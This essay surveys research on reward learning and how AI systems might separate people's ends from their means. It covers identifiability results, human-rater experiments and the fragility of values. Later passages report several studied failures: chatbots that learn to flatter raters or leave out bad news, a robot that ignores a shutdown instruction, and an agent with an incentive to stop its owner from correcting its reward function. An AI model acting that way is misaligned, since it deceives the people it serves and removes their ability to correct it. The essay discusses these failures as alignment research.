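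These results are encouraging, but the task was easy. In each experiment, the learner was given the kind of thing the person wanted and had to estimate a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. It could get that position wrong, but it couldn't infer that the pilot likes firing the engines for its own sake. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would single out one reward function, so they don't address the ambiguity between a reward and its shaped versions.

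They also bound only the error in the learned reward, not the resulting harm. They explain that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, so performance can't be bounded without knowing where the agent will act. The three-state example is one such environment.

A mistake about the person's foresight can badly mislead a learner even when the reward has a simple form. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a short-sighted person in a grid can see a small reward nearby but not a larger one farther off, so she goes to the nearby one. A learner that assumes she sees both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. In their experiments, using the wrong model of irrationality did far more harm than any irrationality the learner knew about.

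In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They used demonstrations from many similar tasks, reasoning that a person brings the same biases to each. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases.

Separating ends from means becomes much easier if the learner knows which mistakes people are likely to make. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman walking through a city to get coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route through the city will conclude that she prefers fast food.

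They turned this into three small mazes and compared two learners. One inferred only which goal the walker preferred, while the other inferred her preference together with whether she knew about the shortcuts. In the hardest case, she reached her favourite goal in only one of the three mazes, where she could get there without a shortcut. The first learner was confident that she preferred the other goal. The second correctly identified her favourite, because a walker who preferred it but didn't know about the shortcuts would take exactly those three routes. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to the second learner's.

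The second learner had only two possible beliefs to choose between, and the researchers had supplied both. An assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables would have to come up with the relevant beliefs about food and health on its own. Still, the experiment shows why it helps to observe someone in varied situations. The learner could infer what the walker wanted from the maze where she needed no shortcut, and what she didn't know from the other two.

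### Beliefs that change, and people who can be trained

Marklund and Van Roy's model gives each person a single, fixed value function. But a person's expectations depend partly on how well she thinks the agent will perform, and that belief may change as she watches it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of a car driving the same route, once faster and once more cautiously.

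People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the good driving. With 46 people in each group, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The researchers counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

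A single value function would therefore have to average over expectations that shift as the agent improves. A learner could estimate a separate value function for each stage of training, but it would need more comparisons.

Dandekar and colleagues instead recommend showing people how the agent really behaves before asking for their judgements. They imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Somebody who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. In their simulations, a reliable agent scored 7.9 when the people judging it knew it was reliable, but only 3.5 when they thought it acted at random half the time.

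Their agent learned what to do directly from people's judgements of each action, so it took on people's false beliefs along with their ends. An agent that had learned only that people want a quick and safe journey could work out for itself whether it drives well enough to take the cliff road. Marklund and Van Roy don't require people's beliefs to be correct, but they do require the agent to plan well. Dandekar and colleagues require less of the agent but more of the people.

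Another approach is to teach people to choose the way the model assumes they do. The standard method would be right if people judged only what a clip shows. Telling them to do this may not be enough, since the judges in the Atari experiments had such instructions and still seem to have looked ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further by teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret in a delivery game. After practising with feedback, each person compared 50 pairs of clips.

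Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model better. Training in partial return also carried over to a new game with different rewards, while training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that regret is tiring to calculate, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating. But a closer fit didn't guarantee a better result, because in the first game the rewards learned from people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly, whereas training in regret led to better ones. Each group had only ten people, and they had all been taught the game's rewards beforehand, which nobody could do in a real task.

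Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return to future work, and nobody seems to have fitted free reward and value functions together to real people's choices. Newer proposals change other parts of the model. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing methods still assume partial return. It proposes a compromise between partial return and regret, in which people need to understand only how the world responds to the agent's current policy, not what the best policy would be. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) drops the assumption that the learner can see the state on which the reward depends. The learner has to estimate hidden states with an imperfect model of the world, so errors in the learned reward can come from its own beliefs as well as the person's.

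## Can better evidence about people separate ends from means?

A better model of choice helps only if the choices contain evidence that separates ends from means. If Alice always chooses between the same vegetables and the same ice cream, her choices alone can't show whether she likes vegetables or eats them for her health, however good the model is. An assistant could learn more by watching her choose when her circumstances change, telling her how to choose, letting her see the result of a choice before she judges it, or asking for her reasons. Researchers have worked out in detail what changed circumstances can reveal, though mostly for simulated people who choose exactly as the theory assumes.

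### Changed circumstances

People drop a means when it stops being the best way to their end. Suppose a shop starts selling an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. Under the logistic rule, Alice still picks vegetables 88 per cent of the time if she likes them, but 12 per cent of the time if she eats them for her health. The assistant could usually tell which was true after observing a few of her suppers.

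A change in Alice's patience can reveal just as much. She values vegetables over ordinary ice cream by $t + wh$, where $t$ is the difference in taste, $h$ is the difference in later health, and $w$ is the weight she gives to the future.

| | Full weight on the future ($w = 1$) | Half weight ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes vegetables ($t = 2$, $h = 0$) | ahead by 2, picked 88% of the time | ahead by 2, picked 88% of the time |
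| Eats for her health ($t = -2$, $h = 4$) | ahead by 2, picked 88% of the time | level, picked 50% of the time |

Two weights give two equations, which is enough to find both $t$ and $h$. But the assistant has to know the weights, and they have to be far enough apart. If each measured lead can be off by up to 0.1, weights of 1 and 0.5 give $h$ to within 0.4. Weights of 1 and 0.95 give it only to within 4, an error as large as $h$.

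Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved general results of this kind. Their learner knows how the world works, how much the person discounts the future and exactly how often she takes each action in each state. She takes better actions more often, and a number $\lambda$ sets how random her choices are. Even then, one environment isn't enough. Choose any function $v$ you like, and the reward

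$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains her behaviour perfectly, with $v$ as its value function. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere means reading her rewards straight off how often she takes each action, as if she never looked ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make this assumption.

Three rooms with two possible steps each have six rewards, but the person's behaviour gives only three numbers, the chance that she steps east in each room. That leaves one unknown per room. Watching her in a second environment adds more numbers but no new rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two environments, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way.

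Observing people in two very different-looking environments can still fail to separate their ends from their means. Suppose the corridor's door is at the east end in one environment and at the west end in the other. One woman just wants to get out. Another wants the same, but also gains 5 from each step east between rooms and loses 5 from each step west between rooms. With only one door, she can't gain more by taking extra steps east, because she has to undo each one with a step west. The two women therefore behave identically in both corridors, down to how often they make mistakes.

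If both doors are now open and each woman starts in room 1, the first leaves by the west door and loses 1. The second walks to the east door, losing 3 for her steps but gaining 10. An assistant that had seen both women in both earlier corridors could not have predicted these choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general reason. The reward stays ambiguous if one kind of shaping in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

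Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent calculation that counts the independent equations the environments supply. With $n$ states, two environments must supply $2n - 1$ of these equations. In a grid of 100 squares, observing two experts was enough to meet the condition when one expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and the other's did so 20 per cent of the time.

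They also found that if something in the world changes regardless of what people do, such as the weather, people's choices can't fully reveal their rewards, however many experts the system learns from. Alice may love rain or hate it, but she can't make it rain, so her feelings about rain as such never affect what she does. This is harmless while the assistant can't change the weather either, but it matters when an AI system can control things that the people it learned from never could.

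A learner may not need the whole reward function, though. Rolland and colleagues give a second test for whether the experts observed so far are enough to find the best policy in a particular new environment. Those experts are enough if watching another one in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid, observing four experts who faced different winds was enough to find the best policy for any other pattern of wind, even though the reward remained ambiguous. In the corridor with two doors, earlier observations aren't enough.

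### Choosing the circumstances

An experimenter can also create situations that reveal what someone wants. In an example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), someone in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square called x. Some of her routes pass through another square, y. She may care only about x, or she may like y too. When the experimenter moves the walls, her routes show that she does like y. In another maze, she goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

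This last observation also shows roughly how much she likes y. Suppose her discount factor is 0.8, she can stay wherever she ends up, and she still goes to x when it is ten steps away and y is four steps away. Then y must be worth between $0.8^7$ and $0.8^6$ times as much as x, or 21 to 26 per cent.

Experimenters could learn a great deal very quickly if they could build any world they liked. Amin and Singh would first have the person choose between staying in one state and moving to another, with no other states available. She would have no reason to choose a state that is only a means, because it would no longer lead anywhere. Once they knew her best and worst states, they would offer her a choice between any other state for certain and a gamble between those two. The procedure needs only about 21 worlds to cover 100 states with an accuracy of 1 per cent, because each world tests many states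 at once. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over a person's surroundings.

They therefore also tested a learner that could only move walls, on a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of many attempts still got at least one square wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes that the learner picked to be informative, its largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it averaged 0.97, almost the full value of one of the smaller rewards.

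Choosing the mazes well therefore makes a large difference, but an error of 0.27 is still 2.7 per cent of the range of rewards. In the worked three-state example, overrating the means by 1.1 per cent of the range is enough to keep the agent in the means state forever.

### One environment with a restricted reward

Fu, Luo and Levine do without a second environment by requiring rewards to depend only on the state. They call a reward *disentangled* if it still leads to the best behaviour when the effects of actions change. This method would fail for the woman who enjoys walking east, since her reward depends on which way she steps.

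Their proof also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if a person can reach either one in a single step from the same place. In the corridor, for example, rooms 1 and 3 are linked because someone in room 2 can step to either.

This condition fails in a world that strictly alternates between two states. Suppose a nurse works every other day whatever she does. A learner could add some reward to every working day and subtract a matching amount from every day off without changing the choices it predicts. It therefore can't tell from her choices whether she enjoys her work and puts up with her days off, or the other way round.

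When the conditions hold, the method can pass a demanding test. Fu and colleagues learned rewards from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs so that it had to find a new way to walk. It found one with the reward that depended only on states, but not with the reward that could also depend on actions.

A deadline is another way to learn more from one environment. With one step left, the owner of the fishing robot has no reason to hook a fish unless she likes having one on the line. Cao and colleagues proved that changes in behaviour as a known deadline approaches can reveal the reward up to a constant. Their result assumes that the learner knows what the final state is worth to the person, that her rewards don't change with time, and that her possible actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

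These methods assume that people notice when circumstances change and respond sensibly. If nobody tells Alice that the new ice cream is healthy, she'll go on eating vegetables, and the assistant may conclude that she likes them. People also keep habits that have stopped being useful, such as reaching for a light switch during a power cut. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model. They tested their methods only on simulated agents, as did Amin and Singh.

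### Telling people how to choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose as the learner assumes. They trained some participants, showed others the relevant numbers beside each clip, and changed the question for others. In each case, they tried to get people to choose either by partial return or by a rule that takes account of the future.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule. In the last two rows, tunnels carried the van to random places. The rule in the final row adds the change in the van's prospects to the reward in the clip, so a lucky jump counts in the van's favour. A rule based on regret would count only whether entering the tunnel was wise.

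| What the researchers did | Intended rule | People with and without it | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's total reward | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed each clip's regret | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
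| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Asked which path reflected "better decision-making" | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Asked about decision-making, with random jumps | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Asked which path people would "prefer to start with", with random jumps | Reward plus change in prospects | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |

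Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew the true rewards. Training is more practical because it needs only a practice game with known rewards. Changing the question takes almost no effort. One new wording made people focus somewhat more on immediate outcomes, but none of the others clearly moved people towards the intended rule. Asking which path to start with shifted people towards regret on one statistical measure, which the researchers hadn't intended.

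Untrained participants' judgments matched regret more often than partial return in both the driving game and the new game. So a researcher who wants people to judge only what a clip shows is working against how they usually judge. People also rated how often they agreed with the rule they were trained in, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.2 for those trained in partial return and 6.3 for those trained in regret.

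The standard method learned poor rewards from people trained in partial return, probably because the random clips seldom included a trip that ended early, rather than because of the training. The same gap had misled the learner in Knox and colleagues' van experiment. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 simulated comparisons that included such trips, the learner more often found a nearly optimal way to drive.

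The results come from people who understood the game. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first experiment on wording for failing a test of the rules or preferring a disastrous clip.

Even after training, a quarter of choices in the original game didn't match the rule. More data would average these out if they were random slips, but some value would remain in the learned reward if they came from thinking ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' plots suggest that training in partial return made people give much less weight to the van's prospects, but the researchers don't report how much weight was left.

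Even a few per cent would be enough to produce the worst outcome in the worked three-state example. Training people could therefore greatly reduce the problem and still leave such an environment unsafe.

### Judging after the outcome

Another approach is to let people see what happened before they judge. If Ben rates his shopping at the till, he may be pleased with the can in his basket because he doesn't yet know it contains anchovies. His rating will reflect what he got if he waits until he has opened the can at home.

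Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied this idea to chatbots that advise customers. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by sounding confident or leaving out bad news. They found that training on immediate ratings could make customers more satisfied with advice that left them worse off. They then tried showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. Training on this feedback produced more helpful advice than training on immediate ratings in tests on shopping, restaurants and choosing courses.

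They also argue that the method can work when the AI system's own model of the world supplies the outcomes, because the chatbot can no longer raise its rating by describing them too favorably. But a simulator can only show consequences that are included in its model. If the model leaves out that a food is bad for Alice, the simulator can't show her falling ill from eating it.

Hindsight removes some false expectations, but it doesn't by itself show what someone wanted. Suppose a flu jab cuts Miriam's risk of flu from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and after a winter without flu she rates the jab highly. A system given only the jab and her rating may still conclude that she likes being vaccinated. To avoid that mistake, it would also need evidence that she didn't get flu, and that she would rather skip the jab if she'd avoid flu either way.

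Luck also affects these ratings. Out of 100 people like Miriam who have the jab, about 95 avoid flu, but 80 would have avoided it anyway. A system would therefore need many outcomes to learn how much the jab helped, but it might have learned more from a single well-informed judgement made beforehand.

### Asking why

The simplest way to find out whether Miriam likes being vaccinated is to ask her. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises because he wants to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain, so avoiding pain is an end.

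De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula that keeps the two kinds of worth apart. The total value of an outcome $o$ to a person is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what it is worth in itself and each impact is the difference she expects it to make to some other outcome $x_i$. If Miriam doesn't care about the jab itself, then $r(o)$ is 0, and everything she sees in it comes from its effect on flu.

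One answer from Miriam can then settle whether the assistant should buy the air filter, which her behaviour left open. If she says she expects the jab to lower her risk of flu by 15 percentage points, the filter isn't worth its price to her. If she says 3 points, she must want to avoid flu much more, and the filter is well worth its price.

Knowing people's reasons also helps predict what they would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour doesn't show that he would hate to find one. But anyone who knows that he cares about his health can infer it. He makes the same point about disasters with no precedent, where past choices are least likely to help. He argues for this approach but didn't test a system that uses it.

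People's explanations of their choices aren't always right. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

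People may also answer strategically. Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people often change their judgements when they think a system will learn from those judgements, sometimes to teach it a norm. Their answers are then some evidence of how they want the system to behave, but may not reveal what they want for themselves.

Language models could make it practical to ask many people many questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had models interview people about matters such as which articles they would like to read. A model could often predict people's later judgements better from their answers than from instructions they had written themselves, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. But predicting judgements is easier than separating ends from means, because a model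 can correctly predict that Alice will choose vegetables without identifying her reason.

An assistant can check a stated reason against what the person does when circumstances change. If Alice says she eats vegetables for her health, the assistant can offer her the healthy ice cream. If she keeps turning it down, even though she believes it is healthy and likes the taste, health probably isn't her only reason for eating vegetables.

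### How well do people do it?

People seem to begin separating ends from means before they can talk. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Later, 69 per cent of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants copied the odd method only when the situation didn't explain it. An adult holding a blanket had an obvious reason to use her head, but the infants could use their hands.

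Later studies have challenged this explanation. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy the head movement when they can match it to movements they can make themselves. In the free-hands version, the adult rested her hands on the table, much as an infant would for balance, but she couldn't do this while holding the blanket. Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracted the infants. So the difference between the two groups may not show that the infants reasoned about the adult's goal.

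Older children often copy steps that plainly do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, with some useless actions mixed in. When the box was transparent, making it clear that these actions had no effect, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children still tended to copy them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children kept copying useless steps even after an adult told them to leave out anything silly.

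## Does an AI system need an exact account of human ends?

Reward learning usually assumes that a person has a definite set of ends for the system to find. If her ends change, or if she partly works them out as she chooses, no method can recover an exact account of them. An AI system would then have to work with an approximate account, and people would need a way to limit the damage from its errors.

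### When a means becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill pointed out that money is worth only what it can buy, yet many people come to want it for its own sake. He thought the same could happen with virtue, which people may first value because it brings them pleasure or protects them from pain, and later value in itself.

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned this into a general claim about adult motives in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). One of his examples is a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs the wages, but he still longs for the sea.

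Evolution may have produced some basic human ends in a similar way. Marklund and colleagues mention research on why people want food and play. Both helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people want them whether or not they want children. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives a similar explanation of human emotions.

So mixing some value into a reward function is a mistake only when the mixture differs from the person's own. The banker wants the sea for its own sake, and a system that treated his longing as a leftover means to wages would misunderstand him.

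A learner with one fixed reward function can't follow such a change. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health, but grows to like them over the years. Given a choice between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream, she picks vegetables 12 per cent of the time at first and 88 per cent of the time later. A learner given equal numbers of choices from both periods sees an average of 50 per cent and concludes that she has no preference, although she had a strong one in each period.

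The learner could let the reward function change over time, but this raises a harder problem, because the assistant affects what Alice comes to like. If it wrongly serves her vegetables every night, she may end up enjoying them, which would make its mistaken reward function correct. Whether that counts as helping her depends on whether the assistant should serve Alice as she was or as she has become, and neither reward function settles that.

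### Preferences that people work out as they choose

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences aren't basic facts about a person. On their account, a person first judges her options by several values, such as beauty or health, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can. Her preference results from this weighing, so it can depend on the context.

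Sometimes a person can't weigh one end against another. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it has to score one country higher or give both the same score. If the scores are equal, a tiny pay rise in one country should settle the matter, but a person who can't compare the two lives would still be torn.

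Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences of this kind. They conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation, and that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. A reward function for single states and actions also can't reward someone for keeping a promise unless the state records that she made one.

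Marklund and Van Roy's theorem is the most hopeful result on separating ends from means, but it assumes that a reward function captures how a person would choose among complete futures. So it doesn't cover someone who can't rank some of those futures.

But a person can be unsure about some ends and quite sure about others. Even if the owner of the fishing robot has no idea how many fish are worth a free afternoon, she knows she doesn't want a fish left on the line until the battery dies.

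Values also depend on one another, which makes them easier to learn, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example showed. A system that only picks songs can work well enough using statistics about other listeners, but he thinks a system that can affect much more of the world will need to infer some values from other values.

In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the same thing can be both an end and a means. A person's health, for example, can matter both in itself and through its effects. The formula still depends on ends, because a means gets its value from what it leads to. If nothing had value in itself, every value would be zero.

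He leaves open whether an AI system should help people do what they want or what they would want if they knew the facts. Even a perfect account of ends wouldn't settle this question. For example, someone might want to smoke only because they wrongly believe that smoking is harmless.

### How much does a slightly wrong goal lose?

Yudkowsky holds that a future shaped by anything short of a detailed and reliable copy of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, and so might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

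Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the effect of deleting a whole value is weak evidence about the effect of smaller errors. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that learn to produce pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A system that learns human values from a lot of data might likewise make small errors but come close enough.

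Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them. The comparison with faces has a weak point, because a picture generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that optimises a learned reward looks for whatever scores highest. The image that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face.

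*On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the reasoning behind the $2\delta$ bound to human values. If an AI system maximises what people want plus an error that always lies between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 by people's own measure.

The three-state example shows that an error can look small and still lose everything. The 5 per cent mixture leaves nothing out, so it has no gap like the missing nose in Grace's comparison with faces. But its error is large compared with what the best policy earns on average, and a system that closely matches people's judgements may fail in the same way.

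A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that leaving out a purely instrumental value makes no difference. This is right in the three-state example. If the proxy gives the means 0 instead of −1, the agent still goes through it to reach the end. Rewarding the means can still be disastrous. But the commenter's example of an instrumental value was autonomy, which many people would call an end, and Yudkowsky worries about leaving out ends.

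### When leaving something out costs without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it is harmful to leave some of a person's ends out of an AI system's objective. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. She gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy with limited resources.

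Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two scores. The table shows one path the scores could take from made-up starting values.

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy total | True total |
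|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the robot improves things even by the designer's own measure, because it moves resources from attributes that score high to attributes that score low, but eventually it moves too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot ever settles into a stable state, it leaves every attribute its objective doesn't mention at its minimum.

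In the table, that minimum is 0, so the damage stops there. For the loss to have no limit, the model needs two conditions:

1. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.
2. For every level of utility $u$, the possible states that are worth at least $u$ form a *compact* set, which here means a closed and bounded one. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches something either impossible or bad.

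The second condition fails if the robot can always swap one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue and the designer always values them equally, because the robot could then keep swapping forever without making her worse off. The condition holds if, for example, each further unit of revenue is worth less to her and each further unit of lost diversity is a greater loss to her.

Conflation is a different error from omission. The theorem about omissions does not apply to the three-state example, because the proxy there includes all three states. The loss is also limited, since no policy gets a reward below −1 per step. Both errors involve a trade-off. The website takes attention away from diversity because its proxy leaves diversity out, and the fishing robot takes time away from landing fish because its proxy rewards holding one too highly.

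Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader case against fixed goals. They consider a very capable agent whose objective scores only outcomes, and ask how much information about a person's wishes that objective must contain to be safe. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

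Here $v$ is the reward below which the result counts as catastrophic. The much lower $b$ is roughly the reward the person would get from an agent with an unrelated goal, and $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

With $v = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two clips gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. According to the paper, real cases are far worse, because just describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case that one was out of reach.

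The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. A second version sorts outcomes into groups and lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. Both assumptions are too strict if de Font-Reaulx is right that people's values predict one another across very different situations. The paper that presents the theorem leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work, so its argument is weakest when people's values are easiest to predict from one another.

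It also stresses that catastrophe comes from an agent's competence, which fits the three-state example. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move earns 4.9 points per step, half the best average, while the agent that optimises the 5 per cent mixture perfectly earns −1.

### Asking before acting

Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, whose wish turned everything he touched to gold, including his food and his daughter. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game in which a person and a robot both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*. The robot does better if it knows what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch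 her and ask questions.

Suppose the fishing robot assigns a 30 per cent probability to its owner liking a fish on the line, at 48 points per step, and a 70 per cent probability to her disliking it, at −1. If it can't ask, keeping the fish on the line has an expected value of $0.3 \times 48 - 0.7 \times 1 = 13.7$ per step, compared with about 10 for landing fish, so it doesn't land the fish. If it can ask, the expected value rises to $0.3 \times 48 + 0.7 \times 9.8 = 21.3$. The gain of 7.6 recurs on every later step, so in the long run it outweighs any points lost once by asking. When asked, the owner says that she wants the fish landed, and the robot lands it.

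The robot has to be unsure about the specific thing it could get wrong. If its learning method has already made it certain that the person likes hooked fish, it has no reason to ask her. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes similar failures, in which a robot with a wrong model of a person ignores her instruction to shut down.

The robot also has to understand her answer. If it learns by the standard method from comparisons of single steps, it may stay at the means even though she usually says to move on, and more answers of the same kind would only confirm the mistake. It would do better to ask her to compare whole futures, such as holding this fish until the battery dies or continuing to land fish and cast again.

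Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to a larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. Although there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, people needed fewer actions to finish a house with the assistant's help. But every goal was a finished building, so the assistant never had to work out whether somebody wanted a wall for its own sake.

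*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It models a robot and a person who each know things the other doesn't. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the robot may serve her ends better by sometimes acting without giving her the chance to switch it off.

### Correcting the goal along the way

People can also let a system act on an imperfect goal and fix the goal when something goes wrong. Suppose the fishing robot holds a fish for 500 steps before its owner notices and resets the reward for holding a fish to −1. She loses about 5,400 points compared with the best policy, but only once, because the robot behaves perfectly from then on.

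In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the robot can do unlimited harm before the person first checks on it, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an attribute missing from the proxy only to gain something the proxy includes, and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

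At each check, she should build the proxy from the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, relative to the resources they use. In the website example, these are the attributes with the lowest scores. She starts with revenue and engagement and stops when all four scores reach 5, which gives the highest true total, 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute constant. This prevents the website's failure, but it doesn't help with the fishing robot, because that robot's proxy mentions every attribute.

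In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues doubt that fixing one failure at a time will be enough for a very capable agent. They think continually learning people's preferences is promising, because people can react to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they haven't shown that this prevents catastrophe.

Correction also fails if the agent can prevent it. Under its proxy, the fishing robot earns 48 points per step while it holds the fish, and it would earn about 10 if it had to land fish instead. If it can predict this drop and acts only to maximize its present reward function, it has an incentive to keep its owner from changing that function.

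### Optimising less

An agent that doesn't pursue its proxy too hard may never reach the behaviour where the proxy is badly wrong. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed ranking a range of ordinary behaviour, such as what people do, by the proxy and having the agent pick at random from the top fraction $q$. No behaviour then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original range.

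Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 anglers land their fish and one keeps it on the line forever. A robot that copies a random angler from the top tenth, as ranked by the proxy, copies that one 1% of the time and earns 9.7 points per step on average. A robot that picks from the top thousandth always copies him and earns −1. So this remedy works if ordinary behaviour is good and the designer knows roughly how selective the robot can safely be.

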